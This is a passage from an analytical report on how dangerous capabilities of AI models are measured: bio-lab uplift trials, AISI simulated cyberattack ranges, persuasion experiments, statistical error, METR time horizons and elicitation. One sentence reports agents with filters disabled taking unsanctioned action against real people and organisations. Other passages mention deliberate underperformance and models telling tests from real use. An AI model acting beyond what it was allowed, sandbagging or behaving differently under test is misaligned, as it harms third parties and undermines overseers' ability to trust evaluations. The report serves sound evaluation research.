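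In this analysis, AI assistance multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by an estimated 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical single task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), and the probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. The 1.42 estimate applies to one task, not the whole process. It also comes from an analysis that the team added after the fact, so it deserves less weight than an estimate from a planned analysis.

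Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but leaving out those who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable. People with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. When the team divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them.

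The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models made a novice several times more likely to succeed at a typical task. A smaller benefit is more likely than no benefit. Whether that benefit is tolerable depends on how many people would try to do harm and how much damage one successful attempt would do, and a laboratory trial can't measure either.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology makes a stronger claim in its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The release summarises the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which reviews two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the release, models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them, but its headline findings include no success rates for this claim. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a few novices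 finished the core sequence using only the internet, so that work was difficult without AI but not out of reach.

The models used in the trial are also now old. Participants did most of the work with the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because biology-specific tools have since reduced some of the errors that held participants back.

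### What held the novices back

The models' failures were clearest in the DNA assembly task, where they often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements instead of just describing them.

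Some participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so lack of effort does not fully explain the result. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

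The trial removed obstacles that real attackers would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so participants did not have to use the product of one in the next. Completing the core sequence was therefore easier than completing a real project, and the trial's success rates overstate what a lone novice could do.

The trial also made success harder than it might be for a serious group, because participants worked alone, could not study outside the sessions, and stopped after eight weeks. A group with more time could practise, hire someone with experience or buy better tools. The uplift might then be larger, because people who understand the work can spot a model's mistakes, or smaller, because they would need less help.

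Specialists misjudged the difficulty in both directions. They overestimated how many people would complete the core sequence. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills people usually learn from a mentor, proved much easier than they had assumed. This is a problem for rule-out arguments, which depend on specialists to identify the bottlenecks.

### A simulated attack from start to finish

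In cybersecurity, a model can carry out the whole attack itself on a simulated network. Success on separate challenges is a poor guide to the result, because the attack depends on a series of steps working together. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). A model that can recover from failures and try another route may succeed much more often, so evaluators have to test the whole attack to measure its success rate.

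Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave similar reasons for AISI's move to simulated networks: capture-the-flag challenges were unrealistic, were too simple, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

AISI's best-known simulated network, The Last Ones, represents a company with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model must steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. The task has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

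In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's result to 3 of 10 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but any complete success shows that the model can do the task.

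Those successes came on a network with no security staff or defensive software, where a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In February 2025, Ghanem described AISI plans that included defensive tools, but AISI still listed those tools as missing after GPT-5.5 appeared.

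AISI built a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-style part of the network, so the result gave little evidence of how well it could attack operational technology. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

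### A better-defended network

AISI's next published range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to a technical fault.

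| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | A planned chain of 32 steps | No route planted on purpose |
| Goal | Steal data from an internal database | Recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator |
| Defences present | No active defenders or defensive software | Protective software on each machine, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators |
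| Defences absent | Monitoring, alerts with consequences, and any response to an attack | Any human or AI response to an attack, and some Windows protections for login details |
| Starting position | Inside the network | Outside the protected part by design, but closer because of a setup error |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a comparison in which the same model had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A leading score on The Last Ones, an undefended network, therefore did not guarantee any success on Zero Energy, which is defended. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A median successful run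 cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The setup error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login details, but they skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they have access to the internal network, but weak evidence of whether they could get that access themselves. AISI plans to test starting from outside and from inside the network separately in the next version.

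The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results a conservative estimate of the models' capabilities. That makes sense for the models' skill, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might all improve their performance. But the results may overstate how well the models would do against a real company, because the models ran with their safeguards off, no one was there to notice the attack and stop it, and they had to reach only one narrow goal.

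The test is harder than reality in some ways, because Zero Energy has no old, neglected machines and no employees who make mistakes, both of which help real attackers. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

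### Persuasion and real donations

Persuasion is easier to measure realistically, because researchers can let a model change people's behaviour as long as the behaviour is harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

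The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The models still shifted opinion 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

A change in a rating is a weak sign of a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were sometimes uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at moving people to political action. They therefore used real money in their fourth experiment, where each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

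The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that had a conversation about a neutral topic. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1, which makes it far more precise than any estimate in the laboratory trial. Each conversation took about ten minutes, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare more than 2,500 people across the two main groups.

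Even so, persuading people to donate less than a pound to a well-known charity is very different from manipulating an election. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger. When the researchers offered them a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The models' effect on political attitudes lasted longer but shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

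The models' advantage also depended on the format. They wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When held to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The result may therefore not carry over to a phone call or a meeting. Still, the experiment compares models with professionals in text conversation on an outcome people care about, which few dangerous-capability evaluations do.

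### Groups that combine people and models

An attacker could use a model as an adviser, let it work alone, or divide the work between models and people. A test of one arrangement may be a poor guide to the others. AISI ran the Astra models by themselves and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, although it expects that a person steering them could improve their results. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so no debater could send text that a model had written. But they let 43 debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Learning from a model may help an expert much less than handing the work over to it.

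Sharing work among people can matter even more. Suppose a project has three tasks and each person has an independent 40% chance of completing each one. One person then has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of completing all three, close to the success rates in the laboratory trial. If five people attempt every task and share whatever works, the chance that at least one of them completes a given task is about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), and the group's chance of completing all three is about 78%.

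These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the group's chance of success. If one novice fails a task because the instructions are wrong, the other four will probably fail too. A larger group is also harder to recruit and easier for the police to discover. But testing people individually can make a project look almost impossible when a small group might manage it.

Which error matters more depends on what a developer wants to show. An exam that ignores practical obstacles tends to overstate danger, so a low score can help rule a capability out. A trial with isolated novices removes some obstacles and adds others, so a low success rate is weaker evidence that a determined group would fail. To rule out that such a group could succeed, a developer would need trials in which teams with mixed skills work for longer, using current models and the best available tools. The designers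 of these trials would have to avoid teaching participants dangerous skills.

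## How large are the errors in the measurements?

The older of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. Evaluators can calculate this sampling error from the number of attempts. More attempts don't reduce errors that come from the test itself, such as a faulty marking program or a bad guess at how hard a task is.

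### Sampling error

If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the standard error of its success rate is about 14 percentage points. The usual shortcut for calculating a 95% interval is to add and subtract about two standard errors, but this fails in small samples. After 0 successes in 10, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval works better because it includes every true success rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. It runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10.

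The two intervals overlap widely. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would appear about 26% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these results don't show it. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

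Arguments that rule out a dangerous capability often rest on a score of zero. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten straight failures therefore put the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 26%. At that rate, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. It takes 59 straight failures to bring the limit below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 on Google DeepMind's hard cyber challenges leaves a limit of about 21%, even if those challenges are a fair sample of their kind.

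A few runs can be enough when the results are extreme, though. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy network, which by the same reasoning implies a true success rate there of at least 78%.

### Why related tasks carry less information

Those formulas assume that every result is independent. Ten attempts on one network may give a fair estimate of success on that network, but they can't show how much success varies between networks. Repeated attempts at the same task also often give the same result. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Six runs on each of 20 such tasks produce 120 results, but not much more information than one run on each.

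Different tasks can also be near-copies of each other. If *n* tasks come in families of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, the tasks are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For example, 100 questions in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 18 independent questions. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 5 points to about 12. An evaluator who reports the smaller figure makes the test look much more precise than it is.

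METR allows for this in its test suite, which has roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families. According to METR's March 2026 analysis of its methods, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate its confidence intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and measures how much the result varies.

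When two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is usually more reliable than either score alone. If the suite contains too many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference changes less.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to address this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

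METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If METR has no usable time for a task, a researcher usually estimates one. The model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

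Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%. If *h* is 2 hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

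The steepness matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable success. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. Both figures measure how difficult a task is for people. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations corrects the misreading that they show how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

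### Few long tasks, wide intervals

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, but strong models fail too few of the tasks. METR's January 2026 update enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest. No task exceeds 30 hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
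|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The top three rows are January figures and predate a correction METR made in March. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that is weak evidence of a better measurement, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

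METR staff warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, gave the same warning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but still revised her forecasts upwards because of the result. That is reasonable, since even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, matched the previous Claude model's point estimate.

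### Errors in fitting the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raised it for strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake was small compared with the published intervals, but unlike sampling error, it had pushed all the strongest models' results in the same direction.

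Other choices in the analysis matter more. METR's analyst took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's estimated horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. Because there are hardly any very long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

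A few hard tasks can instead lower the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR's original estimate of its horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025.

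When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' results changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks on which it did very well. The model may just be good at that kind of work. Its training data could also have contained the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

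### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. These random errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although the analyst was very unsure of that figure.

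Some biases also affect all the times together. METR thinks its times are too long as a measure of professional work, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample drawn from its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a bias that makes the times too short. METR counts only the people who succeeded, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. Including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moves every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

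The growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. In a forum post that was not peer reviewed, ErnestScribbler changed the treatment of these times in several ways, and the doubling time of horizons never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because making every task twice as long would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the trend.

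Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing their times. After METR's January update, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

Even a well-measured growth rate may not describe steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose almost evenly over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

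More recent models have made the problem worse. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no figure it considered robust, partly because the result depended on how METR counted cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer tests, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help to locate the 50% point, but timing people on them costs more, so the shortage of measured human times may continue.

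### Broken questions and faulty marking

All these calculations assume that answers are scored correctly, but audits of well-known public benchmarks have found that they often are not. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of SWE-bench. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, just over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In a separate review that year, it found defects in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

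OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be broken for its audit, so the 59.4% defect rate applies only to those problems. But the faulty problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the full set of 500, while the sampling error of a score near 80% on 500 problems is less than 2 points. Once a benchmark is large enough, checking its problems improves accuracy more than adding new ones.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also contained errors, although experts wrote the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

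None of these benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, and specialists who write weapons or cyber tests may be more careful. But these tests are often secret, so far fewer people can notice mistakes. The best direct evidence comes from METR, whose suite is mostly private. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together about a third of the suite. It generally did so because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the marking program had errors. Some of the changes may have been minor, and METR deserves credit for reporting them, but an organisation that reports no corrections has not shown that its tasks are better.

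Secrecy protects a test from contamination, which inflates scores, but it also lets other defects last longer, and some of them lower scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, but the marking program rejects all correct answers on 15% of them. The model's expected score is 51%. In a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, this error makes the model look safer than it is. Developers could reduce the risk without publishing anything dangerous by letting outside specialists attempt the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

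Automatic marking can also be too generous. METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code that passes its tests may still be too poor to use. METR's newer tasks depend more on judging the whole result, which brings back disagreement between human markers. In one task, a model designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it.

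### Changing the setup and repeating the test

A model's score also depends on the software evaluators use to run the test. When METR moved from its own software to a widely used system built by the UK institute, it tested five models with both on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the changes could have been due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the newer task suite, the two systems gave almost the same results for all three models that METR compared.

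So the choice of software was a minor source of error here, at least between two well-developed systems. The large drops that Emmerson and colleagues found when they tested reworded requests suggest that wording can matter more.

METR's estimates changed when it repeated the work with better tasks. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which was still inside the earlier interval. The estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its earlier interval of 4.0 to 16.1.

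Some apparent successes disappear under closer checking. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Training times vary a little from run to run, so a model that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will tend to select a lucky one. Repeating the best result from scratch removes this bias, which matters most when the real effects are this small.

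### What reports should disclose

Readers can judge these errors only if the developer publishes enough detail. Under STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, a developer should disclose how each dangerous-capability test relates to a threat, how the test was built and marked, and how the developer elicited the model's ability. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the scores, compare the scores with human results and explain how it used them to reach its conclusion. METR staff contributed to the standard, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says it concentrated at that point on chemical and biological weapons, which left out cyberattacks and AI research.

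Government evaluators want much the same information. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the views of a ten-member network that includes the United States, Japan and the European Union. The members agreed that reports should include uncertainty estimates and enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be.

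The number of attempts can change what a result means. In OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was three percentage points higher than Sol's. With 200 attempts each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 10 points either way, so the models might be equal or Sol might be better. Reliably detecting a true gap of three points would take more than 4,000 independent attempts with each model.

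System cards also rarely include the tasks or full transcripts. Developers have good reasons to withhold them in biology, but without them readers can't find faulty questions, and even a carefully calculated interval doesn't account for the error those questions cause. A developer could at least state how many tasks it checked by hand, how many it discarded, and whether it discarded them before seeing the scores. Discarding tasks after seeing the scores makes it easier to reach the result the company wants.

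### When a noisy result is enough

A crude measurement can support a sound decision if the result is far from the threshold. In late 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, an almost fivefold range. METR still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, and a more precise figure would hardly have changed that. Even at the top of the range, the model would have had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person under six hours, which is far short of running a research programme by itself.

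A developer using a noisy test should compare the threshold with the top of the uncertainty interval to rule a capability out, and with the bottom to rule one in, rather than relying on the point estimate. The interval should also account for known faults in the test, which often cause more error than sampling does.

The safety margin shrinks as models improve. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of two equals about four months of progress. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans almost a year of progress. A result safely below a threshold in spring may therefore be weak evidence that the model released in autumn is also below it.

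Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows what happens when the result is close. The company's line is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August 2026 it said its models had not reached it. METR then studied the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement: since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a speed-up of about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

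Both ranges include the threshold. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed it. Someone who preferred the lower end of the range could use the same numbers to defend the company's earlier position. Rerunning the benchmarks would not settle the matter, because much of the uncertainty is about what caused the speed-up. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Until there is better evidence, the cautious course is to treat the threshold as crossed, as Google DeepMind does when it can't rule a capability out.

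## Does a low score show that the model lacks the capability?

Even a precise score records only what a model did in one test. A model that fails a task may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, had poor tools, misunderstood the instructions, refused to help or deliberately underperformed. Completing the task within the rules does show that the model can do it, so a score is a lower bound on the model's capability. Better elicitation brings the score closer to the true capability.

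*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to perform well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill, so asking a model to act as a professional translator counts, but including a dictionary does not. The model exhibits the capability only if it performs well with the prompt somebody actually uses. Under this definition of possession, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because somebody may find a better prompt after the model is released.

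### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. It isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it shows unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

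With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so it can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
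|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses set to "high", the gap was 45 points. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so their higher scores did not come from spending more.

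OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the benchmark and the older GPT-5.5 only 0.4%, so both models looked almost incapable of playing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra were consistent with this finding.

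ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. But to rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs to test the model with the best setup an attacker could plausibly use. OpenAI already uses the two settings in its own products, so an attacker could use them without any special skill.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

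### Prompts, attempts and refusals

A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell if records of conversations came from tests or from real use. Using the same set of questions for every model understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best and worst of the 12 models were only 0.13 apart, so the choice of questions could have changed their ranking.

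Extra attempts can raise scores further. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let six models submit answers repeatedly within a run and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Success rates were 6.4 percentage points higher on FrontierMath and 17.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam than when only the first answer counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not.

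The value of extra attempts depends partly on whether someone can tell when one has succeeded. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a novice growing cells may wait days and may not know which step went wrong. Giving the model unlimited attempts with immediate feedback is therefore a realistic way to test how much it would help the hacker, but probably overstates how much it would help the novice.

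A model that refuses a task scores lower whether or not it could have done the task, so evaluators try to prevent refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, but its summary doesn't compare their scores. The UK institute also disables some safety filters when it tests for misuse. Removing safeguards makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it is hard to say how much stronger without results from both versions.

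It can also be risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents with internet access and some filters disabled took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Computing budget in cyber tasks

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model can read and write during a task. Until late 2025, this limit rarely mattered much in cyber tests because models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

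AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *s*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, *B*₀ is a smaller budget and *k* is the gain per doubling, then

*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*(*B*₀) + *k* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

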